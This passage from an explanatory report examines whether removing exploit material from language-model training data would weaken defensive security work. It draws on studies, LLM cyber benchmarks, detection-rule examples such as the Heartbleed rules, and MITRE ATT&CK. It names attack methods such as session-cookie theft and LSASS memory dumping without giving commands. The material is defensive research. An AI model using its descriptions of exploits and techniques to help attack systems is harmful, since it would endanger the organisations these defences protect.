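The results leaned towards the attack course, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. *Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education* (Mink and Greifeneder, 2010) also reports only a tendency in its favour. The two courses overlapped a great deal, which may have hidden a real difference. Like the attack students, the defence students installed a rootkit and tried out its functions, and the final test included a rootkit from the same family.

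Hooshangi, Weiss and Cappos, in *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?*, compared attack and defence skills in a class of 75 students at New York University. Each student wrote a program to enforce permissions on files, then tried to get past everyone else's. Students who wrote good defences also tended to write good attacks, but good attackers weren't reliably good defenders. A student could exploit a bad assumption in someone else's code and still make one in their own. For example, programs that assumed only one file would be open at a time were likely to fail when someone opened several, and a single attack of this kind broke many of them.

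This is a correlation, and it concerns writing secure code rather than spotting intruders. But it suggests that learning to attack isn't enough to make someone good at defence. Perhaps people who can anticipate many attacks have most of what they need to carry one out, whereas an attacker can succeed with one good idea.

### The same models as attackers and defenders

Researchers can have the same language model both attack and defend. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt at this in *Cybersecurity AI*, which is now mainly of historical interest because they used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. They ran 23 contests of 15 minutes each. Each of the 46 teams had one agent to attack the opponent's server and another to defend its own identical server.

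The defending agents detected a flaw in 60.9% of cases and repaired at least one in 54.3%. The attacking agents got into the opponent's server in only 28.3%. Teams that were good at one task were not always good at the other.

| | Attacker got in | Attacker did not get in |
|---|---|---|
| Defender detected a flaw | 9 teams | 19 teams |
| Defender detected no flaw | 4 teams | 14 teams |

The comparison favoured the defenders, who had full control of their own server, while the attackers started with only an address. Many defenders also damaged the server they were protecting. When Balassone and colleagues counted only repairs that kept the server's services available throughout, the defenders' success rate fell to 23.9%, which was not significantly different from the attackers' rate. It was 15.2% when defenders also had to keep the opponent out. The two lead authors worked for Alias Robotics,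 which developed the agent software.

Balassone and colleagues suggest that language models are better suited to recognising patterns than to creating new attacks, which would make defence the easier role for them. Newer models don't fit this explanation well. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on 39 hacking puzzles and on 31 questions about two recorded intrusions, which the models investigated by searching logs.

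| Model | Hacking puzzles solved | Investigation points earned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 93.9% |

The percentages in the two columns measure different things, but the rankings are informative. Opus 4.8 ranked last of the three at attacking and first at investigating. Kassianik and colleagues counted refusals as failures, but that doesn't explain its low attack score. It refused only 5 of 117 attempts at the puzzles, and solving all five would have raised its score to only about 80%. However, the investigation exercise is old and public, and some models could answer questions from it without seeing the logs.

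A model that is better at attacking is therefore not necessarily better at investigating. But all three models were probably trained on a lot of text about attacks, so their scores can't show how well a model would investigate if it had been trained on very little.

Saebo and colleagues separate the abilities more finely in CyberDualEval. Their benchmark contains 430 tasks, each with three phases, and the model starts each phase afresh. The researchers built automatic checks for 401 of the 1,290 phases. The last column of the table gives the refusals of GPT-6 Astra, the model that came closest to helping with all the safe requests and refusing all the risky ones.

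| Phase | What the model receives | What it has to produce | Phases with a check | Refusals by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security analysis | Source code | An explanation of a flaw in it | 190 | 5 of 430 |
| PoC | Source code and a description of the flaw | Input that makes the flaw show itself | 125 | 430 of 430 |
| Exploit | Source code and a description of the flaw | Code or input that achieves an attacker's goal | 86 | 430 of 430 |

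Claude Opus 5.5 also refused every request for a PoC or an exploit. It refused about half of the analysis requests too, but succeeded on 78.1% of the safe requests it accepted. These refusals are very weak evidence that the models can analyse attacks but not carry them out, because 99.5% of the closed models' refusals came from the providers' filters or from switches to another model.

The three open-weight models are more informative because they rarely refused. They succeeded on 61.9% to 68.2% of the safe requests (the analyses and the less dangerous PoCs) and 59.3% to 63.6% of the risky ones (the exploits and the other PoCs). These results show no sign of a large gap between understanding a flaw and exploiting it. However, the models had a description to work from in every phase except analysis, where they had to find the flaw themselves. The checked analysis tasks did tell them which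 files to search. The checks also covered different flaws in different phases, and each model had only one run.

Two smaller experiments show how the ability to produce a PoC can help a model produce an exploit. Saebo and colleagues gave open-weight models a working PoC and asked for an exploit. When the PoC was already close to a real attack, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 flaws, compared with 15 without one. On nine flaws where the PoC only showed that the bug existed, neither of the two models tested produced an exploit.

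In the other experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra kept its earlier work as it moved from analysis to PoC to exploit on a set of 50 tasks. Its success rate on risky requests rose by 6 percentage points, and the average number of steps in the exploit phase fell from 15.2 to 5.3. Understanding a flaw apparently helped the model exploit it. Showing that defence depends on attack skill would require evidence that practice in exploiting flaws makes a model better at analysing them, which this experiment didn't test.

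### Varying exploit skill on its own

A better test would change a model's exploit skill without changing its knowledge of the traces attacks leave. A developer could take a model that had seen very little attack material and train four versions for the same length of time. The first would be trained only on ordinary software and network traffic, the second on logs and reports of attacks with the working exploits removed, the third on exploits without the logs and reports, and the fourth on both the exploits and the logs and reports. The developer would then have each version attack isolated servers to confirm that their exploit skill differed.

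Researchers would need to test each ability with its own task. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) points out that when a model attempts a whole penetration test at once, an early mistake can hide skills it would have needed later. So if a model misses an attack in a day's traffic, researchers should still give it the relevant recording and ask it to name the technique. If it names the wrong one, they should give it the right name before asking it to write a detection rule. They would also have to switch off refusals or count them separately.

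To test prediction, a separate team would see each rule and change the attack until it got past the rule, checking each time that the attack still worked. The models' rules would have to catch variants that none of the models had seen in training. The researchers could count how many variants each rule caught before the team got past it, and how many false alarms it raised on ordinary traffic.

If the model trained on traces alone did as well as the one trained on both, exploit skill would add little to detection, and a filter that removed only working exploits would probably do detection little harm. If the two were equally good at noticing and naming attacks but the model trained on both caught more variants, that would be good evidence that prediction depends on being able to perform the attack. The researchers could then give the weaker model a short note on what an attacker can change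 and what must stay the same. If the note closed the gap, defenders could get most of the benefit from good documentation, without a model that knows how to write exploits.

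## What detection rules contain

Defenders publish thousands of detection rules, so anyone can check how much attack material they contain. Suricata and Snort rules describe network traffic, YARA rules describe the contents of files, and Sigma rules describe events in logs. Rules in all these formats combine traces of attacks with knowledge of ordinary systems, but the proportions vary widely.

### Three rules, field by field

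The *Rules Format* page of Suricata's manual gives an example rule for detecting bots, which are infected computers that receive commands through the chat system IRC.

| Part of the rule | What it does | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| `drop tcp` | Blocks matching traffic | The defender's choice |
| `$HOME_NET any -> $EXTERNAL_NET any` | Limits the rule to traffic leaving the defender's network | Knowledge of the network |
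| `flowbits:isset,is_proto_irc` | Requires an earlier rule to have identified the connection as IRC | Knowledge of IRC |
| `content:"NICK "` | Finds the ordinary command for choosing a nickname | Knowledge of IRC |
| `pcre:"/NICK .*USA.*[0-9]{3,}/i"` | Finds nicknames that contain "USA" and, later, at least three digits | Names that bots have used |

The other fields are mostly labels and a reference number. Only the nickname pattern comes from an attack, and it is crude. It ignores case, so the rule would also block a person who chose the name Susan2004.

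YARA's documentation gives an example rule for a banking trojan, a program that steals bank details. The "meta" part holds a description. The "strings" part lists two short byte sequences and the 26 capital letters of the alphabet in jumbled order. The "condition" part makes the rule match any file that contains at least one of the three. Everything the rule searches for comes from the malware, though these fragments can't infect anything by themselves. The rule's author needed to know about normal files only to pick fragments that harmless programs don't contain.

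YARA rules can also describe legitimate software. *Writing robust Yara detection rules for Heartbleed*, from the security firm NCC Group, uses them to find programs that include a vulnerable version of the encryption library OpenSSL.

*Sigma-Hunter* (Davaslioglu and Kompella, 2026) quotes a Sigma rule that detects the use of curl, a common download tool, to read files on the machine where it is running. Two fields identify the program by its current file name and by the original name stored inside the file. A third checks the typed command for `file:///`, the standard prefix for a local file's address. The condition requires both the program and the prefix. The attack knowledge in the rule is the idea that an intruder might use curl this way, and nothing in it comes from malware or an exploit. The rule works only because ordinary users seldom use curl to read local files.

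### Describing the flaw instead of the exploit

A rule that matches one exploit can fail when an attacker rewrites the exploit. *Shield* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2004) proposed network filters that describe the vulnerability instead. Its simplest example is Slammer, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that attacked Microsoft's SQL Server. An exploit-specific signature would match some of the worm's bytes, whereas Shield's filter blocks any message to the vulnerable service that is longer than the space the service has set aside for it. Rewriting the worm doesn't help the attacker, because only a message that is too long can overflow the space. A defender who knows the size limit can also write the filter before anyone has built an exploit.

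The Microsoft researchers checked this approach against the company's 49 security bulletins for 2003. Twelve described server flaws that a worm might exploit, and the approach suited all of them. Another 24 described flaws that attackers could exploit only if a user did something, such as visit a malicious website, and most of these were hard to filter. The Slammer filter raised no false alarms on 36 test messages, although the protocol had only 12 message types. Wang and colleagues also warned that attackers can see where a flaw is even more plainly from such a filter than from a patch, so a rule that contains no exploit can still help someone build one.

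Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, gave the idea an exact definition. They define a vulnerability as a program *P* and a condition *c* that marks unsafe behaviour, such as writing outside a block of memory. Running *P* on an input *x* produces a trace *T(P, x)*, the sequence of instructions that the program carries out. The set of all exploits is then

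*L* = {*x* : *T(P, x)* satisfies *c*}

A perfect signature matches every input that exploits the vulnerability and no others. In one small example, a program copies a web address into a space for four characters. The sample exploit sends the address /AAAA, which has five. The signature looks for the letter G, then any number of spaces, then at least five other characters, so it would catch any address that is too long.

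Their system starts with one working exploit. It follows the program's instructions until something goes wrong, then works out which other inputs would reach the same point. It took just over a second to produce a signature for the web server ATPhttpd, and the researchers call that signature almost perfect. It matched only requests that begin with "GET", although they say "HEAD" requests could exploit the flaw too. They had chosen to miss some attacks rather than block harmless traffic. Their signature for BIND, a program that looks up internet addresses, raised no false alarms on a million real requests.

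This method started from an exploit, but little of it remained in the finished rule. *ShieldGen* (Cui, Peinado and colleagues, 2007) also started from one attack, but generated variants of it and tested which ones still worked. Both methods automated some of the reasoning that an experienced attacker might otherwise do, but someone still had to supply an attack.

### The Heartbleed rules

Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that became public in April 2014, led defenders to write several different rules within days. A computer on an encrypted connection can check that the other computer is still there by sending a "heartbeat", which contains some data and states its length. The other computer returns a copy of the data. Vulnerable versions of OpenSSL didn't check the stated length. If it was greater than the actual length, the server filled the rest of the reply with whatever was next in its memory,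 which could include passwords.

The day after the announcement, NCC Group (2014) published a rule that matches eight bytes sent by a public test script. The bytes mark the message as a heartbeat request in version 1.1 of the encryption protocol TLS, give the size of its contents as 3 bytes, and falsely give the length of its data as 16,384 bytes. Those eight bytes are the whole message, so the rule contains the complete proof of concept. NCC Group warned that the rule would detect only that script. *Signature for the TLS Heartbeat extension*, a mailing-list post (Julien, 2014), quotes two such rules that differ by one byte, one for TLS 1.1 and one for TLS 1.2.

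Suricata's developers took the other approach. Chifflier (2014), in *OISF branch, master, updated. suricata-2.0-24-gd476c65*, added a check that compares the claimed length with the real one. The current code, published by the foundation OISF, adds 3 bytes to the claimed length for the message type and length fields, and raises an alert if the total is larger than the message. The test script's message claims a length of 16,384 bytes, which brings the total to 16,387, but it contains only 3 bytes, so the code raises an alert.

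Writing this check did not require an exploit, because *RFC 6520* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012), the standard for heartbeats, already required computers to discard messages whose claimed length was too large. The repaired OpenSSL code, in a copy hosted by the standards body ETSI, makes much the same comparison. The rules that Julien recommended for Suricata name only the result of the check and contain no bytes from an attack.

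But the length check couldn't work once two computers had set up encryption, because an outside observer can't read the claimed length. According to Talos, Cisco's security research group, many early rules read the encrypted bytes as the length anyway. The resulting number was usually too large, so the rules raised false alarms on legitimate heartbeats. Talos avoided this mistake because it had built its own exploit before any were public, and that exploit sent heartbeats after encryption had started.

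Talos therefore relied on the number of requests and the size of replies, which remain visible. A normal OpenSSL heartbeat is 61 bytes. One of the official Snort rules raises an alert after five replies of more than 128 bytes within a minute.

| Attack | Rule for the script's bytes | Suricata's first length check | Snort's rule for large replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test script with TLS 1.1 | Catches it | Catches it | Catches repeated attempts |
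| The same request with TLS 1.2 | Misses it | Catches it | Catches repeated attempts |
| A claim of 4,000 bytes instead of 16,384 | Misses it | Catches it | Catches repeated attempts |
| A request sent after encryption starts | Misses it | Misses it | Catches repeated attempts |

Suricata has since narrowed the gap by also raising an alert when an encrypted reply is longer than the encrypted request.

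Talos' experience is good evidence that building an exploit can improve a rule, but weaker evidence that defenders need to build one. Under RFC 6520, computers should not send heartbeats while setting up a connection, so a careful reader could have realised that legitimate heartbeats would normally be encrypted. Many rule writers missed this, perhaps because the public exploits they studied used unencrypted heartbeats.

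### The Pyramid of Pain

How long a rule stays useful depends largely on how easily attackers can change what it matches. David Bianco's *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013) ranks the traces attackers leave by how much trouble it causes them when defenders block each kind.

| Level, from easiest to hardest to change | Example from the parts company | What the intruder has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The fingerprint of the downloaded program | Change a single bit of the file |
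| Network address | The address of the control server | Switch to another address |
| Domain name | The C2 domain | Register another domain |
| Network and host artefacts | An odd phrase in the malware's web requests | Work out what gave it away and alter the program |
| Tool | The malware itself | Find or write a replacement and learn to use it |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Collecting records in an archive and sending it out in pieces | Learn another way to work |

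A hash goes out of date quickly because changing even an unused part of a file gives the file a completely different hash. Bianco drew the pyramid after Mandiant published a long report on a Chinese espionage group. Readers eagerly discussed the report's list of domains but paid little attention to its information on how more than 40 of the group's tools behaved.

The pyramid is an expert's ranking and doesn't measure how long rules last. It also leaves out false alarms, which are often a bigger problem near the top. Hardly any legitimate programs contact an intruder's C2 domain, but many archive files and send them to another machine at night.

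### False alarms when attacks are rare

A rule can have high precision (few wrong alerts) and high recall (few missed attacks) in a laboratory and still raise too many false alerts in practice. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless events that trigger it, may look tiny. *Buttercup* (2004), a method for detecting exploits by the memory addresses they contain, had a rate of 0.01% in its best version.

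Suppose a company has 10 million connections a day, of which 10 are malicious, and uses a rule with a false-positive rate of 0.01% and a recall of 90%. The rule catches 9 attacks and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so its precision is 9 / 1,009, or 0.9%. If an analyst spends five minutes on each alert, a day's alerts take 84 hours to review. In a test with 1,000 malicious connections and 1,000 harmless ones, the same rule would catch 900 attacks and probably raise no false alarms.

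Defenders can reduce the number of alerts by making exceptions, since one backup program may cause hundreds of identical ones. They also leave some rules off. Juniper's *SSL*, a notice from the network equipment maker, advises against general use of one of its Heartbleed signatures, because the signature slows the equipment a great deal and may raise false alarms.

Anomaly detection needs no description of an attack. The software builds a statistical model of ordinary activity and flags anything unusual, so it may catch an attack that nobody has seen before. But it also flags harmless changes, such as a new supplier or a late stocktaking, and its alerts don't tell the analyst what kind of attack to look for. Talos' Heartbleed rules are a useful compromise. They look for heartbeats that differ from normal ones, and the defenders knew to check heartbeats only because they already knew about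 the flaw.

### Language models that write rules

Writing a rule that a detection program will accept is the easy part, though some models fail even at that. In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), models with fewer than 4 billion parameters produced no valid Snort rules, while 87% of Llama 3.3 70B's rules were valid. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) tested systems that turn written threat reports into Sigma rules. One system, LLMCloudHunter, focused on indicators such as addresses, which limited how many rules it could write and kept them near the bottom of Bianco's pyramid.

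Davaslioglu and Kompella tried to train small models to write better Sigma rules. They turned 3,635 public rules into 7,663 examples and used about four-fifths of them for training. The tasks included writing rules, explaining them, predicting false alarms and assigning labels from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. The researchers kept all the examples from one rule in the same set, so that no model was tested on a rule it had trained on. The test had 188 prompts, each containing a description of a threat and a request for a rule.

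The table gives scores out of 10. Selectivity means how well a rule avoids matching harmless events.

| Model | Valid format | Detection logic | Selectivity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, untrained on rules | 3.84 | 3.56 | 4.17 | 4.61 |
| Sigma-Hunter, based on Mistral 7B | 9.29 | 8.04 | 7.95 | 8.17 |
| Phi-4, untrained on rules | 7.89 | 6.20 | 6.28 | 6.82 |
| Sigma-Hunter, based on Phi-4 | 8.17 | 8.01 | 7.90 | 8.03 |
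| gpt-oss:20b | 9.08 | 7.83 | 7.45 | 7.88 |

The curl rule shows that a rule can have a valid format and still be too broad. The version from the general-purpose model gpt-oss:20b checked for `file:///` but not for curl, so it could match any program that opens a local file this way. That version got full marks for format and 4 out of 10 for selectivity. Sigma-Hunter's version checked for both curl and `file:///`.

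The task was easier than it sounds because the model mainly had to assemble a rule from hints in the prompt, which already contained the field names, some of the values to search for and the way to combine them. The language model gpt-oss:20b, which was also one of the models tested, scored everything except format and fields by comparing each answer with the published rule. Nobody ran the rules on real logs, so the selectivity scores are untested judgments. The trained model's small lead over gpt-oss:20b may not mean much, but its improvement over the untrained Mistral model is large enough to take seriously.

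*RuleAutoPilot* (2026) describes a more realistic test, in which models write Suricata rules directly from recordings of malware traffic, without a threat report or analyst hints. The system runs each rule on the original recording and on harmless traffic, and sends failures back for repair. The test set has 1,296 malware recordings and 1,172 harmless ones. Because these numbers are almost equal, a rule's precision will look much better than it would on a company's network.

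### Public rule sets without exploit strings

A filter that removed exploit strings from training data would delete the main part of NCC Group's Heartbleed rule, because the string that rule matches is the attack itself. It would leave Suricata's length check and the curl rule intact. It would affect the banking-trojan rule only if the developer counted harmless fragments of malware as attack material.

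A cruder filter would do more damage. A keyword filter might delete the Suricata rules in Julien's post, which contain no exploit, because their labels include the words "possible exploit attempt". A filter that removed whole documents would delete the post because it quotes older rules that contain attack bytes. The model would then lose a useful example of replacing a fragile rule with a more robust one.

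Losing specific strings, such as hashes and domains, would matter less because they are often out of date by the time a model trained on them is released, and a defender can supply current ones in the prompt. Old rules are useful for learning how to choose a pattern, but a model would learn this poorly from rules with their most important bytes blanked out. A developer could restore some of this ability with a small, carefully checked collection of rules, since Sigma-Hunter needed only a few thousand. But its base models had not been filtered, so the experiment doesn't show how much a filtered model would learn from the same collection.

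With a sample in the prompt, a filtered model could probably still do the parts of rule writing that don't require remembering an exploit. These include turning indicators into rules, translating rules between formats, and adding exceptions for the company's backup program. They also include drafting a rule from a traffic recording and correcting it after each test, much as the SuriCap participants did without any measurable benefit from earlier security knowledge.

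Rules for attacks that nobody has recorded yet are a harder case. Given the heartbeat standard and OpenSSL's patch, a filtered model that understood protocols might well work out the length comparison. But it might not notice that the length would usually be encrypted, and testing the rule only on the public script's traffic would not reveal the mistake.

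## Attack catalogues, threat reports and threat modelling

Detection engineers often use catalogues and reports written by other defenders to decide which attacks their detection rules should catch. These works consist largely of descriptions of attacks, because someone who wants to recognise or prevent an attack needs to know what it looks like, how it develops and whom it tends to affect.

### MITRE ATT&CK

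The best-known catalogue, MITRE's ATT&CK, grew out of exercises in which a red team attacked part of MITRE's own network and a blue team tried to catch it. In Help Net Security's *MITRE ATT&CK project leader on why the framework remains vital*, Adam Pennington recalls that observers of a 2013 exercise noticed that the red team wasn't behaving like real intruders. Bejtlich had made the same complaint about red teams four years earlier. The observers asked for changes but had no common vocabulary to explain what they wanted. They turned to data from real attacks, and by the end of the exercise they had a basic spreadsheet.

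The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue describes intruders' behaviour in terms of tactics, techniques and procedures (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK*, 2018). A tactic is an intruder's goal, such as obtaining login details. A technique is a way to reach that goal, such as copying login details from the operating system, and many techniques have more specific sub-techniques. A procedure is the exact way a particular intruder carried out a technique. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, most of the catalogue's information comes from public threat intelligence and incident reports.

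The first public version of ATT&CK, in 2015, had 96 techniques. Version 20 was released on 13 October 2026. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), its part on company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. That part also describes 178 groups of attackers, 842 programs they use and 57 campaigns.

Technique entries link to advice on detection and prevention. Since version 18, according to ThaiCERT's *MITRE Releases ATT&CK Framework Version 18 with Enhanced Threat Detection* (2025), the detection advice has consisted of a detection strategy, which gives the general approach, and analytics, which give the logic for a particular platform. According to D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*, the strategy for social engineering is to look for a suspicious conversation followed by an unusual action, such as a password reset or a payment approval.

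Version 20 has 703 detection strategies and 1,770 analytics for company networks, but only 44 mitigations. Detection takes much more detail than prevention because each technique leaves its own traces, often different ones on Windows and Linux, while one precaution, such as multi-factor authentication, can hinder many techniques.

### One technique, part by part

One sub-technique concerns LSASS, the part of Windows that handles logins. The table follows the structure that Strom and colleagues give for technique entries.

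| Part of the entry | What it contains | Level of attack detail |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | The intruder wants login details | General concepts |
| Description | LSASS keeps login details in memory, where an intruder with enough rights can read them | General concepts |
| Procedure example | The espionage group APT28 uses PowerShell, a Windows command tool, to inject code into LSASS and copy its memory | One step of a full intrusion, without the commands |
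| Detection | Which logs show a program reading LSASS's memory | Recognition of attack traces |
| Mitigation | Settings that keep the login details out of reach | General concepts |

The group's name in the procedure example may help an investigator work out who is responsible, and the mention of PowerShell suggests which logs to check. But an attacker who reads the example also learns a method that has worked. A filter that removed only operational passages might delete the example and leave the rest, while a document-level filter would also delete the advice on detection and prevention.

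ATT&CK's entries on attackers' software are often shorter. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which is part of MITRE, reproduces a two-sentence description of evilginx2. It describes an open-source attack tool, built on a common web server, that can sit between a victim and a real website and capture passwords and session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. The description covers only general concepts, although the references include the tool author's announcements.

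### An advisory on the invoice-server attacks

Governments and security companies also publish reports on particular campaigns. Suppose a national cybersecurity agency finds that the parts company's intruders have robbed a dozen other distributors, and issues an advisory.

| Part of the advisory | Example | Level of attack detail | If only operational passages go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | The intruders enter through the file-transfer server, find a database password and send out records at night | General concepts, arranged as the outline of an intrusion | Stays |
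| Indicators | The C2 domain and the malware's hash | Recognition of attack traces | Stay |
| Commands observed | The crafted file name and the search for passwords | Working exploit and steps of an intrusion | Go |
| Detection rules | One rule for a command shell started by the file-transfer program, another for the crafted file name | Recognition, but the second rule contains the exploit | Only the first stays |
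| Advice | Install the patch and restrict outgoing connections | General concepts | Stays |

A document-level filter would remove all five parts. Losing the advice would matter least, because ordinary security guides repeat it, and the indicators would soon be out of date. The narrative is harder to replace because it connects the steps, so a responder who finds an intruder on the file-transfer server knows to check the database next.

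The narrower filter would keep that connection but remove the commands, which investigators use as traces. Many are ordinary commands that administrators also type, so the developer would have to decide whether a search for files containing the word "password" counts as attack material.

Detailed reports can also serve as plans for an attack. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) reconstructed five real intrusions, each with between 10 and 22 steps, from public incident reports alone and replayed them on a test network. This took expertise, but it shows that some reports contain most of what a skilled attacker would need.

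Language models do this less completely. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that turns threat reports into plans for imitating an attacker. One plan it produced with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, included only 19 of the 54 techniques in the source report.

A developer might use a model to edit reports passage by passage. *A SoK for SoCs* also tested whether models could remove details that identified the victim while keeping those that described the attacker. When the instructions put privacy first, Claude Opus 4.8 removed all 92 planted details and only one item it should have kept, but GPT-5.5 wrongly removed 50 items. Deciding which attack details are dangerous is probably harder, as the crafted file name shows.

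### Threat modelling before deployment

Threat modelling means asking, before a system goes into use, what could go wrong with it and what to do about it. Suppose the parts company plans a new invoice server. Suppliers log in and upload files, which a program stores. Employees log in with a password and a code from their phone to read invoices and customer records.

STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, takes its name from six categories of threat.

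| Category | A question about the new server |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Could someone log in as an employee? |
| Tampering | Could a supplier change an invoice after approval? |
| Repudiation | Could a supplier deny having sent a false invoice? |
| Information disclosure | Could one supplier read another's invoices? |
| Denial of service | Could huge uploads fill the disk? |
| Elevation of privilege | Could a file name run as a command? |

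The designers need the six categories and a good understanding of their own system. They could ask the last question, which might have prevented the original break-in, without having seen an exploit. But STRIDE doesn't supply the answers. A designer might decide that nobody could log in as an employee without the code from the phone, but someone who had read the description of evilginx2 would know that an attacker can pass the code on to the real site and steal the session cookie.

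An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and works backwards. Here the goal is to read the customer records. The attacker could exploit the server and find the database password, trick an employee and get around the phone code, or bribe someone who has access to the backups. The designers add up the costs of steps that an attacker has to combine, then look for the cheapest route. With invented costs in dollars, the cheapest attack costs

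min(5,000 + 100, 500 + 1,500, 20,000) = 2,000

Tricking an employee is the cheapest route. If the company switches to hardware keys that can't be used through a fake site, raising the cost of getting around the second proof to $30,000, the attack on the server becomes the cheapest, at $5,100. The designers can do this arithmetic without an exploit, but they need some knowledge of how hard each attack is to estimate the costs. The tree is also misleading if they leave out a route they have never heard of.

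A model built from ATT&CK helps with that problem. The designers look up the techniques that intruders have used against similar companies and check each one against the plan. This would probably bring up stolen session cookies and passwords in configuration files. It might miss the file-name flaw because, as Strom and colleagues warn, ATT&CK doesn't list every way to attack software. They refer readers to MITRE's catalogues of attack patterns and weaknesses for what it leaves out.

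The best approach for the new server would be to start with STRIDE and then check for omissions with ATT&CK. A model that had lost most attack material could probably still do the first step. It could do much of the second with the ATT&CK catalogue in its prompt, though it would have to judge which of the hundreds of techniques mattered.

### Technique coverage as a measure of protection

Companies also measure their defences by counting the ATT&CK techniques they can detect. This count can be misleading because intruders can carry out one technique in many ways. Suppose a company has one detection rule for each of 100 techniques, and each rule catches one of five common procedures for its technique. The company can claim 100% coverage while missing 80% of those procedures.

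Trying to raise the number can even make detection worse. Intruders run `ipconfig`, a standard Windows command, to learn about a network, so ATT&CK includes it. But administrators run it all the time, so an alert for each use would give analysts more false alarms than they could check. A rule for `ipconfig` would also miss an intruder who got the same information through PowerShell.

Strom and colleagues make most of these criticisms themselves. They consider full coverage unrealistic and say that ATT&CK was never meant as a checklist. They argue that the catalogue helps defenders find gaps, which they can then rank by what real attackers do and test by imitating them. This is a good argument for the catalogue, since a technique that leaves no trace in any of the company's logs is a real blind spot. It does not justify the coverage percentage, because an attacker using a technique marked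 as covered may still get past the detection rule.

### Language models tested from memory

Some tests of threat-intelligence work require a model to recall facts, while others supply a report or let the model search for one. *CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared these conditions across ten models, the newest from 2025. In its linking tasks, a model reads an entry from one catalogue and must find the matching entry in another, such as the type of weakness behind a published vulnerability.

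| Task | From memory | With ordinary search | With search adapted to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking catalogue entries | 4.5% | 65% | 97% |
| Naming the ATT&CK techniques in a supplied passage | 54% | 54% | 60% |

The linking result suggests that a filtered model would lose little here, because even unfiltered models depended on search. But the score from memory may be misleadingly low. An older test, CTIBench, also asks models to match vulnerabilities to weakness types (*Bridging the First-Hour Gap*, 2026), and the small model Qwen3-8B scored 53.5% on it without looking anything up (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, *MiST*, 2026). Differences in wording or scoring between the two tests probably explain some of the gap.

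Ovadia and colleagues also further trained Qwen models on text generated from ATT&CK, threat reports, Sigma rules and similar defenders' reference works, along with some general material. The 8-billion-parameter model's score for naming techniques in reports rose from 9.4% to 60.2%, above GPT-5.4-mini's 53.2%. Some of this gain may come from learning ATT&CK's labels, which a user could supply instead. As with Sigma-Hunter, the starting models were unfiltered.

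Identifying the attackers remained difficult. The trained model got only 23.8% of those questions right, up from 15.0%, and GPT-5.4-mini got 29.8%. Strom and colleagues advise against identifying a group by its techniques alone, because many groups use the same ones. These models can barely identify attackers, so a filter would take little of that ability away.

### Tests that supply the evidence

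Understanding a threat report can take knowledge from outside it. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tested models on reports from government agencies and the security firm CrowdStrike, and some questions required identifying attackers the report didn't name. The models, which are now old, answered 43% to 53% of the questions correctly when given page images of the reports, and 5 to 10 percentage points more when given the text instead. Partly correct answers earned no credit.

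*A SoK for SoCs* used newer models and rawer evidence. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GLM 5.2 read automated records of what 45 malware samples did on a test machine, then named the ATT&CK techniques. All three scored 0.71 or 0.72 on a scale that penalises both missed and false techniques, where 1 is perfect. Opus 4.8 found 227 of the 254 techniques but also named 161 that the evidence didn't support. None of the models identified masquerading, in which malware poses as something harmless, in any of the 21 records where it occurred. The researchers concluded that the models knew the techniques but had trouble judging the evidence. Pasting ATT&CK into the prompt might not fix that.

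How the supplied material is organised matters too. In *CTIFoundry*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the same catalogues and reports either as plain files or through tools that follow the catalogues' cross-references. The tools, which came with written instructions, raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.610 to 0.829. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.745 with the tools, higher than GPT-5.4 with plain files. A company with a filtered model might therefore gain more from well-organised sources than from a larger model.

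*CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) took threat reports away from agents writing detection rules. The five models' total scores fell by 0.08 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers called the reports essential. But the total included points for finding a relevant report, which the agents automatically lost. For Claude Opus 4.6, those points were worth about 0.10, more than its whole drop of 0.08. The quality of the models' rules fell by only 0.01 to 0.07.

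The agents could still read a description of the attack, search the logs, look up techniques and draw on their training. A filtered model would have learned less in training, so losing the reports might hurt it more. Written advice could make up for part of this. When Chakraborty and colleagues gave GPT-5 Mini experts' notes on how to investigate and write rules, its score for identifying techniques rose from 0.22 to 0.44. Its total score rose from 0.37 to 0.43, which closed a third of the gap to GPT-5, but it got no better at running successful searches of the logs.

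## Analysing malware that resists analysis

Many threat reports depend on a malware analyst taking an unfamiliar program apart. The analyst rarely has the source code, the readable text that the malware's author wrote. Working out what a program does without its source code is called reverse engineering. Malware authors expect this, so they often build their programs to slow analysts down.

### From suspicious file to report

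At the parts company, the analyst begins with triage, a quick check of what the program from the invoice server might be. Nobody has reported the program's hash before. The analyst searches the file for readable text, such as web addresses, and finds hardly any.

The next step is static analysis, examining the program without running it. A program normally contains a list of the operating system functions it uses, such as those for opening files or connecting to the internet. This program lists only a handful, which suggests that most of its code is hidden.

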